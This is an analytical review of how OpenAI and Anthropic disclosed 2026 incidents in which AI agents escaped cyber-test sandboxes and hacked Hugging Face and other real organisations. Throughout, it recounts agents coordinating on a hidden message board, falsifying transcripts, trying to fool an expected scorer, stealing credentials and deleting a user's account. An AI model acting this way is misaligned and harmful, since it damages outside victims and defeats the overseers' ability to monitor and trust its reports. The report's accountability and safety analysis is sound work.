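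The Record also pointed out that OpenAI hadn't specified what data the models had reached, how long they had had access, or which software was at fault, and that the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face. The accounts were more incomplete than contradictory, since OpenAI presented its version as "one example" and the August report includes the route that Hugging Face had described. OpenAI didn't say whether it had told any authority, and it didn't answer when Combs asked (*Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026).

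It was unclear at first how many models were involved. OpenAI blamed "a combination" of models, "including" GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released that month, and an unnamed, more capable model. KQED cited a Bloomberg report that there were three. When Fortune asked, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company had mentioned two and had called it a combination, which left the number open. In August OpenAI put the number at two.

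Because the model was unnamed, there was also confusion about whether OpenAI had already written about it. On 20 July, the day it connected the two investigations, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a model that had behaved in unwanted ways during internal use. That model had also escaped a sandbox. The next day's post refers to this article without explaining whether the two models were the same. Kahn and Forlini wrote that they were, while Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) called the earlier case a separate incident.

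OpenAI promised to keep investigating with Hugging Face and to share more about the flaws, the incident and its findings when it finished, but it set no date. It also listed steps it was already taking, including working with the maker of the flawed software on a fix, giving Hugging Face trusted access, and tightening controls on its own research systems even though this slowed research. In the same disclosure, it invited other defenders to apply for trusted access.

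### The argument over framing

Many critics objected to the tone. Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the post "a masterclass in branding and marketing" that underplayed what had happened. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, said that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers would have written his press release. Combs quotes both, along with Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, who compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and said nobody would marvel at the chemistry.

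Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that talk of AI "going rogue" shifts blame from the company to the model. His criticism fits OpenAI's general approach. The company described the models as "hyperfocused" and wrote that they went to "extreme lengths", but it wrote much less about the people who had set up and monitored the test. However, OpenAI didn't use the word "rogue" in its post; the word came from news coverage.

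Some people dismissed the whole affair as a stunt. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, found 81 uses of "marketing" in one online discussion. He answered that a stunt would have required Hugging Face to take part. This is a good argument, since Hugging Face had described the intrusion and gone to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward. It doesn't answer the milder complaint from Heather Ceylan, the security chief at Box, that both companies came out looking a little too good, which could be true even if the incident was real. OpenAI's post ends with a grateful quotation from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, that also argues for open AI development.

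### Pressure for more

By 24 July the demands had become more specific. Forlini (2026) collected several of them in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, asked for a transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge had been aware of the hacking or whether its subordinate agents had drifted away from its aims. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, posted 13 points for OpenAI to address.

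Some complaints were unfair. Penligent, a security company, published a table that listed the task and the reason for targeting Hugging Face as undisclosed, but OpenAI had explained both, at least in outline.

On 23 July Brockman told reporters that the company was still investigating. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report after a review with external advisers, under its board's Safety and Security Committee, but still gave no timetable.

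Meanwhile, reporters were filling in the dates. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face* relays a Reuters story in which Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, gave the dates as 11 to 13 July. Other sources told Reuters that OpenAI had realised its role only after Hugging Face's notice, that staff had found clues in the logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before hearing from OpenAI. An OpenAI spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" but declined to identify any. When a company disputes a report without specifying the errors, readers cannot correct it. In this case the broad outline was right, and the main dates were close to those OpenAI gave in August.

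### The updates of 28 and 29 July

On 28 July OpenAI added seven points above its original text. The first did the most to change the impression the text had given. On 21 July OpenAI had called the unnamed model "pre-release", which normally means that a release is coming. Now it described the model as an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, and said it had deactivated and encrypted the model. The correction mattered to OpenAI's business because, as Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) noted, the company was seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model.

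OpenAI also wrote that no models "planned for upcoming release" had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. This wording did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part but was already on the market. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) nevertheless reported OpenAI as saying that none of the models involved were intended for public release. OpenAI's statement also covered only the Hugging Face breach. In August, the company added that a relative of its next model, Astra, had broken into OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July.

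Second, OpenAI named the flawed product as Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages and supplies them to other machines. This was probably the most useful sentence of the month for readers outside the two companies, because organisations that ran Artifactory could now check for an update. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, linked to JFrog's release notes, which list eight CVEs. OpenAI had good reason to withhold the name on 21 July, when it was still working with JFrog on a fix.

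The third point, about cooperation with Hugging Face, mostly repeated the original post and added only that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. In the fourth, OpenAI said it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach. This did not rule out smaller incidents, and OpenAI disclosed some in the fifth point.

The models had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and prepare the attack, used another to store data, and only read from the other two. OpenAI added in parentheses that models had also entered "a few accounts" during other evaluations. This disclosure deserved more attention than it got, because it meant the Hugging Face case was not the only time OpenAI's tests had reached outsiders' accounts.

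OpenAI did not name any of the services and wrote that it would "continue to notify service owners directly". The phrase implies that it had already notified some owners, but not how many. It also does not cover the people whose accounts the models had entered, who had more to do than the service owners because their credentials were exposed on the internet.

One name still came out the same day, when Seetharaman, Satter and Cai reported for Reuters that an agent had exploited a customer's code on Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, confirmed this and stressed that the customer had left an opening anyone on the internet could use, and that Modal's own platform had not been compromised. OpenAI referred Reuters to its update when asked about Modal, and gave Fortune (2026) the same response. Hugging Face's technical timeline, published the day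 before, had already mentioned an unnamed outside provider, so OpenAI may have disclosed the four accounts partly because the story was coming out.

Leaving Modal unnamed did not protect it much. Axios called Modal the second company that OpenAI's agents had hacked, in the same article that carried Bubna's denial. On 29 July Hugging Face amended its timeline to make clear that the intruder had not compromised Modal's infrastructure, which Forlini describes as a quiet change. OpenAI handled its revisions better, because it dated its updates. The passages that Willison copied on 22 July remain unchanged below those updates. However, a reader who skips to the original text still sees "pre-release model" with no correction beside it.

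On 28 July, OpenAI also listed the kinds of public web tools, such as text-sharing sites, that the models had used without breaking into them. It didn't name the tools, so administrators had nothing specific to look for. OpenAI committed to reviewing the incident under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks.

The two points OpenAI added on 29 July were mainly a response to public pressure. OpenAI disclosed that CrowdStrike, a security company, had been helping since the early days to check what the models had done in OpenAI's network, in Hugging Face's and elsewhere. OpenAI had also engaged two organisations to assess the models' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which employs Greenblatt, one of OpenAI's more persistent questioners.

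METR and Redwood were to publish the terms and scope of their work along with their findings. This commitment was more useful than the reviewers' names because it would let readers see what the reviewers had been free to examine. Schulman's questions about the models' reasoning were still unanswered, and it was still unclear when OpenAI had realised its part in the breach. The reviewers' findings and OpenAI's report both came out on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

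### What early publication gained and risked

If OpenAI had waited for its full report, Hugging Face's users would have gone five more weeks without official word on who held the stolen credentials, which a criminal might have sold. Wolf told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets and shown no interest in anything a human attacker could sell. That behavior makes much more sense given that the intruder was looking for test answers.

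The attribution also ruled out a plausible explanation that mattered to an ongoing political debate. Hugging Face had named an unrestricted open-weight model as one possible culprit, and Axios's story on the breach reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Other companies that run cyber evaluations also benefited, because they learned on 21 July that the weak point had been the software that fetched packages for the sandbox. Even without knowing that this software was Artifactory, many of them could check their own setups that day.

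OpenAI could not have kept the secret for long, because Hugging Face knew by 20 July and journalists had several sources within days.

The usual danger in publishing early is error, and OpenAI avoided it reasonably well. Its July updates mostly added to the first text, and the clearest correction was to the description of the unnamed model. OpenAI didn't have to correct any figures, partly because it had given almost none, whereas Anthropic had to correct one in its espionage post within a day.

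Haste doesn't excuse all of the omissions, however. On 21 July OpenAI could not have known everything its models had touched, and it was right not to guess. But it did know when its alert had gone off, when it had first contacted Hugging Face, and how the two teams had made the connection. Those details would have prevented the misunderstanding about who detected what, and OpenAI withheld them until August.

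OpenAI also knew by 20 July that the agents had used somebody's account at another service, because it had found the credentials there. The post of 21 July mentions no affected organisation other than Hugging Face and the unnamed software maker. OpenAI could have written that it had found signs of activity on at least one other service and was still looking. Instead, the public heard about the other accounts a week later, on the day Reuters reported one of them.

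## The Hugging Face breach: the full reports of August 2026

OpenAI gave its next public account on 5 August, in a Black Hat talk by Eric Wallace, a safety researcher, and Michael Dalton, a security engineer. Forlini's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported their disclosure that the agents had been working together for months before the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), an internal research model had first exploited a flaw in OpenAI's own testing infrastructure on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach.

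On 26 August OpenAI published a 38-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own. In July OpenAI had described a single test that went badly wrong. The August reports showed that agents had been misbehaving since the spring, that some OpenAI staff had noticed, and that the company had already repaired its systems once and restarted the tests.

### Warning signs from May to July

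The trouble began during training in May. OpenAI found that agents unable to finish a task had started leaving notes for one another in Artifactory, the package store they all shared. Other agents answered the notes, which created a message board that OpenAI hadn't planned. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet through Artifactory. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI doesn't say which team this was, whom it told or what it did next.

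Agents were also using other people's Hugging Face accounts by then. They had found users' credentials exposed on the internet, and on 26 May they used some of them to create a repository and a small application on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. It doesn't say when it discovered the activity, or whether it told Hugging Face or the account holders.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to the test and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents kept their access for another week, until their heavy traffic knocked Artifactory offline late on 4 July.

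While restoring the service, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and reported it to JFrog, the software's maker, on 6 July. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had internet access again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response. That is fair for May, when an odd note in a shared folder would have been easy to dismiss. On 27 June, however, the responders did not need hindsight, because they already understood what the agents were doing and let them carry on. The restart on 7 July is easier to defend, since OpenAI had found and closed a flaw. But OpenAI seems to have treated the episode as a product fault, when the agents were likely to look for another way out.

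Part of the explanation is poor internal communication. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware in early July of the message board or of how much the communication between agents mattered. If so, what the on-call staff learned on 27 June probably never reached them. People at OpenAI had noticed the hacking at least twice, which some press accounts missed. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, for example, describes two months of hacking "without anyone realizing".

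### What OpenAI could have disclosed on 21 July

Most of the new facts about OpenAI's own conduct were already known to somebody in the company when it published its first post.

| What the August reports added | What OpenAI knew by 21 July |
|---|---|
| From May, agents left one another messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team had seen both around 26 May |
| On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory | Responders had found evidence of the takeover on 5 July |
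| On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and let the test continue | The responders knew at the time |
| On 4 July, agents caused an outage; tests resumed on 7 July | OpenAI had opened a security incident on 5 July |
| Agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers | Probably not the number |
| About 1,200 agents used the message board, and some 700 joined the attack | That there was a board, but not the numbers |

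OpenAI wrote its first post in a day, and a large company can't always gather everything it knows that quickly, so it would be unreasonable to expect a full history of May. It is more reasonable to expect the post to cover the events of July. On 20 July, the day before publication, responders shut down 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They could hardly have done this without knowing about the board. The takeover earlier that month had been a formal security incident, and it involved the same software that OpenAI's post blamed for the escape.

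OpenAI could therefore have disclosed in one more sentence that agents had compromised the same software two weeks earlier and that the company had resumed testing after a repair. Other companies running cyber evaluations would have learned that fixing one flaw might not be enough.

The August report makes OpenAI's 28 July statement that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face breach look worse. On 19 July agents had gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, a detail that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlighted. By 20 July OpenAI was rebuilding the affected systems. Perhaps the July statement covered only outside organisations, in which case OpenAI should have said so.

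The dates also show that OpenAI was much better prepared to report a software flaw than a change in its agents' behaviour. It told JFrog about the flaw within a day or so of finding the takeover, but had no comparable routine for telling its own leaders that agents were cooperating to get round restrictions. OpenAI has since promised one. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

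For Hugging Face's users, the most useful new details in the August reports were about the extent of the damage. The 41 servers process datasets for the site, and agents gained complete control of at least one. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI probably couldn't have established any of this by 21 July, because Hugging Face held much of the evidence.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

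METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' effort to learn about, and then fool, an automated scorer that they believed would check how they had got each answer. They had worked out how to generate the test answers by themselves within hours of starting to communicate, but held back from using them because they expected this check. Nearly everyone had misunderstood the motive, including OpenAI, which wrote in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions.

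OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

OpenAI's report, published on the same day, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's explanation is probably better, because it is based on the recorded reasoning of more than a thousand agents and explains why they continued after they had the answers. METR did find some agents that wanted solutions or credentials, so OpenAI's explanation isn't entirely wrong. The difference matters to other testers because a company that accepted the July explanation might conclude that it only had to hide the answers better.

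Both reports identify impossible tasks as a cause of the breach. In OpenAI's internal runs, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. METR cites an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way. Other developers can now remove such tasks or more closely monitor the agents that receive them.

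METR also counted over 70,000 messages and files on the main board. It found between three and six agents that had thought about alerting a human, but none did. OpenAI therefore had to rely on its monitoring. OpenAI said its closest monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on staff using coding agents, not on research tests like this one.

### How the independent investigation worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and made three two-day visits to its offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

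OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The answer was one of the more useful parts of the report, though the question might look like an invitation to blame the benchmark.

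The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. The investigators' remit was the behaviour of the agents, so it did not cover the decisions OpenAI's staff made about the alert of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, although both events fell within the period under investigation.

The evidence arrived in stages, which greatly affected the findings. OpenAI had planned only the first visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts (records of what a single agent did and thought) and received about 200 more during that visit, along with the full set of messages late on the final day. They told OpenAI that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader data, but OpenAI chose to proceed with the data they already had because assembling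 the rest would take too long.

During the second visit, the investigators tried to match a random sample of messages to transcripts. The results suggested that they had transcripts for only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger sample, put the share at about 30 per cent, and invited the investigators back. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. METR estimated that the final collection of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board.

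They learned only on that third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, in at least 96 cases, or about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests aimed at a scorer the agents imagined, not at people. A report based on only the first two visits would have missed this finding, which bears on whether anyone can trust such records.

The investigators couldn't use the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but couldn't run experiments to find out why. They could query GPT-5.6 Sol, which was behind the other 5 per cent, and OpenAI removed that model's cyber restrictions so that it could read the material.

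METR relied heavily on Sol because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text). It lists this reliance among the main limits of its work. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so METR warns that its report may be too charitable to them. METR noticed no case of Sol deliberately misleading it, but could not rule this out. Wijk called the model "very credulous" in another newspaper's story carried by The Indian Express.

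The investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. It limited the report to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others and labeled them as such. A private version had over a hundred direct excerpts. METR stated at the front of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

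Neither report is an independent check on the other. OpenAI used METR's findings to prepare its own report, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to confirm it. When the reports agree, they sometimes rely on the same source. For example, METR's account of the weeks before 7 July relies largely on OpenAI's statements and a single transcript.

### What stayed undisclosed

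Several gaps remained after 26 August:

- OpenAI calls one affected service "Organization 1". Agents used a customer's account there to store stolen credentials and other material from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the service beyond that account, but the service's other customers can't tell that they might want to check their own.
- In July OpenAI had mentioned two further accounts, on two other services, that models had only read. The August report doesn't describe them.
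- OpenAI is still reviewing its own response to incidents of this kind. It hasn't explained who decided to continue the test on 27 June, on what grounds, or who approved the restart.
- METR had written about how OpenAI trained and used the internal model, and OpenAI redacted some of it as intellectual property.
- Forlini noted that OpenAI hadn't published the prompt it gave the agents, and that it didn't reply when asked. METR partly fills this gap. The instructions told each agent to use one specific flaw and warned that other methods would fail.
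- Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs but doesn't know what. OpenAI's report offers no explanation.
- OpenAI still didn't say whether it had told any authority about the incident.

It is also unclear what happened to the early messages. METR wrote that, according to OpenAI, the switch to a new Artifactory on 6 July erased everything then on the board. OpenAI's report says the company preserved the old system's storage, and it quotes a message from May. Both statements can be true if the new system started empty and OpenAI kept a copy of the old one. In that case, the investigators never saw some of the earlier evidence.

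Some of these gaps have ordinary explanations. Naming Organization 1, for example, could embarrass a company that did nothing wrong, as had happened with Modal. The lack of a review of OpenAI's own decisions is more serious in a post-mortem. OpenAI explained well why the models misbehaved and candidly admitted that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour, but it gave only a few sentences to why people didn't intervene. Outsiders may learn more through the courts or the states, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week, according to Axios.

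### Were the terms too narrow?

Much of the criticism concerned the investigation's limits. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) listed commentators' questions, including why METR and Redwood had only six days on site and why OpenAI had confined them to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own network, and no outsider published an assessment of that break-in.

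On 28 July, a day before its agreement with OpenAI, METR had set out a more ambitious scope for independent investigations of incidents like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether the developer's fixes would work. The agreement included neither task. It also left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR had acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

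Readers took up the argument on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post presenting the report. One commenter objected that the team was far too small. Another refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the same people next time. The second commenter praised the investigators and wanted developers to grant the kind of access the US transport safety board has after a crash.

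METR's own text gives this complaint some support. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions. Their disclosure shows that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill can feel pressure even when nobody applies it.

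The case for OpenAI is that it acted voluntarily. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that nobody had required OpenAI to publish so much detail, and described the outsiders' access as a further voluntary step. That access was also unusual compared with earlier work. When METR (2025) reviewed some of OpenAI's experiments on misuse of an open model, it signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. In 2026 the investigators read over a thousand unredacted transcripts, questioned nine researchers, and returned twice when their data proved incomplete. They called the exercise an excellent precedent.

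The best evidence that the investigation was somewhat independent is that it contradicted OpenAI on the motive for the attack. OpenAI could have refused to provide further data to keep the matter quiet, but it supplied records that strengthened the finding. The investigators' six days on site were a smaller problem than they appear, since they also worked off site and revised the report several times. The choice of questions was a bigger problem, because a longer investigation of the same seven questions still would not have covered 27 June.

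### Assessors inside the companies

During that investigation, METR and Redwood were also testing a different arrangement at OpenAI, in which each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. From 21 July to 11 August, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its products, but the evaluators had not verified this.

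On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That may well be right, because the pilot had examined an older version that OpenAI was already expanding. But outsiders had just found weaknesses in that older version, and the public didn't learn of them until 22 October. Readers in August would have judged OpenAI's claim more cautiously if they had known.

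Both companies then moved towards longer-term access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. OpenAI followed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms on publication differ considerably:

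| Arrangement | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review for OpenAI, 2025 | The methods behind one set of experiments | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August 2026 | Six days on site, with records that OpenAI supplied | OpenAI could redact non-public information; METR could describe the terms and flag important redactions |
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff | OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a broad summary; the evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
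| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | An agreed scope for each | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

An assessor already inside the company could help with the problem that slowed the August investigation, because someone who knows the systems can more easily tell which records are missing. They might also hear about an alert like the one of 27 June while the test was still running. Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger on paper than OpenAI's, since OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope and the scope was the main weakness in August. But Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

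Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are a further complication. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly for the work and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it still needed OpenAI's permission to enter the building.

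## Anthropic's search of its own test records

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July gave every company that runs cyber evaluations a reason to check its own evaluations. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 evaluation runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from a test that should have been offline. It found six runs in which a model had then entered a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The earliest dated from April 2026. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, had realised that the tests were connected to the internet.

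### A week from search to publication

Anthropic started searching its test records on Thursday 23 July. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day, after seeing transcripts in which Claude might have been online, and by Friday it had found all three incidents. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday 27 July and published on Thursday 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third. In September it wrote that it had notified everyone affected.

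Anthropic didn't explain why it waited over the weekend to send the notices. The tests had ended and the organisations had already been unaware for some time, so the delay probably did little harm. But the models had got in through basic weaknesses, which a criminal could also have found.

Anthropic's disclosure was much quicker overall than the 2025 espionage report. It also gave the dates of the search and the notices, while OpenAI's first post on Hugging Face lacked comparable dates.

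### What the models had done

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious effects. The fictional company in its exercise shared a name with a real one, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data, the live records the business runs on.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's automated defences detected and removed the package, but this did not reveal that an AI developer's test was behind it.

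When the third model, an internal research model, couldn't reach its practice target, it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

The models had no barrier to break because the connection was open, but some news coverage made what happened sound like a jailbreak. For example, Chan (2026) is headlined *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* now carries a correction explaining that the models did not "escape".

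### What outsiders could do with the report

Anthropic gave the exact names of two of the three models, which it had not done in its 2025 espionage report, and described the third as an internal test model. It named none of the victims. That was reasonable, since they had done nothing to invite the attack, but it left other companies under suspicion. The next day, Sharma (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Incident* that his firm, StepSecurity, was not the security company in the PyPI case and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. Other firms that scan new packages may also have had customers ask whether they were the company involved.

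The report was less useful to anyone who might have installed the package. Anthropic gave indicators to PyPI's team, but it didn't publish the package's name, as the security vendor Corgea pointed out, or the date it went online. With those two facts, a company could have searched its own installation records in minutes. Anthropic also didn't mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems. In September it wrote that it believed all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. If so, the omission did little damage, but readers in July couldn't have known that.

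Anthropic promised to release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI run within a week. It held back the other transcripts to protect the organisations involved. The PyPI transcript seems to have come out on 9 September, about five weeks late, and Anthropic's long follow-up post of 31 August doesn't mention it. The transcript is still useful because it lets outsiders read what the model did and how it reasoned, whereas OpenAI had released only excerpts.

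### What the first search missed

The transcript accompanied Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable. The model tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. It then gained administrator access to an outsider's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

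Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the records so that it could publish quickly in July, but the agents missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR's upcoming review of the incidents, so preparing for an outside review improved the disclosure. The post of 31 August still refers to three incidents. Anthropic hasn't said whether it had found the fourth by then, or when it notified the victim.

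Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It scanned them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Anthropic later extended the review to tests that are supposed to use real websites, which led to another report in October, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*.

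The September assessment changed several other parts of the July account:

| | July report | September assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Earliest | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and got into a database | Also downloaded user records in bulk and deleted a user's account |
| Mythos 5 | One package, online for about an hour | Three versions, online for less than an hour |
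| Internal model | Broke into one company's application | Also downloaded files and left a remote-control script |

The deleted account is the most troubling addition, because destroying someone's data is a different kind of harm from reading it. Anthropic may have told the company privately in July, but its public description of the damage was too mild. The assessment also had two errors, which Anthropic corrected the next day in a dated note. The first version gave the package's time online as about 90 minutes and described the internal model as having entered several neighbouring systems, when it had entered only one.

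Anthropic has been less careful about updating its original report. It promised in the report to make updates if details changed, and on 3 August it fixed a small error about OpenAI's test. But the report still gives the number of incidents as three and the earliest date as April, with no note directing readers to the later findings.

### How well log review works

The search found intrusions that the victims, the tester and the developer had all missed, and it found the first three in two days. Any organisation that keeps its transcripts can run a similar search, and Anthropic urged other labs to do so. METR wrote in *Update on Security at METR* (2026) that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and it promised a fuller account.

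The method's main weakness is that it finds incidents late. Anthropic had the record of the January incident for about seven months before anyone looked at it, and by then a victim may have deleted the logs it would need for its own investigation. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. In the spring it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it wrote that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

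A search can also miss incidents in the records it covers. In September Anthropic tested one of its systems for reviewing transcripts after the fact and found that it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The reliability of a clean result therefore depends on the quality of the search, so organisations that report one should describe how they searched. Anthropic described its search reasonably well in September but gave little detail in July.

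Three incidents in 141,006 runs do not show that such behaviour is extremely rare, because Anthropic described these as runs in which Claude "could have obtained internet access" and never disclosed how many had a live connection. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took the phrase to mean that all of them did, which is probably too many. If only a few hundred did, the models attacked outsiders in a much larger share of connected runs than three in 141,006.

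METR wants companies to log incidents of this kind systematically, as The Decoder reported. Anthropic's own answer in August was to catch them earlier. It built a classifier that blocks a model's action, ends the task and alerts a person when the model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets online. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices:

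- Keep the test offline by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to get out of the sandbox first, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task can be solved.
- State in the prompt what is in and out of scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end any run that goes out of scope.

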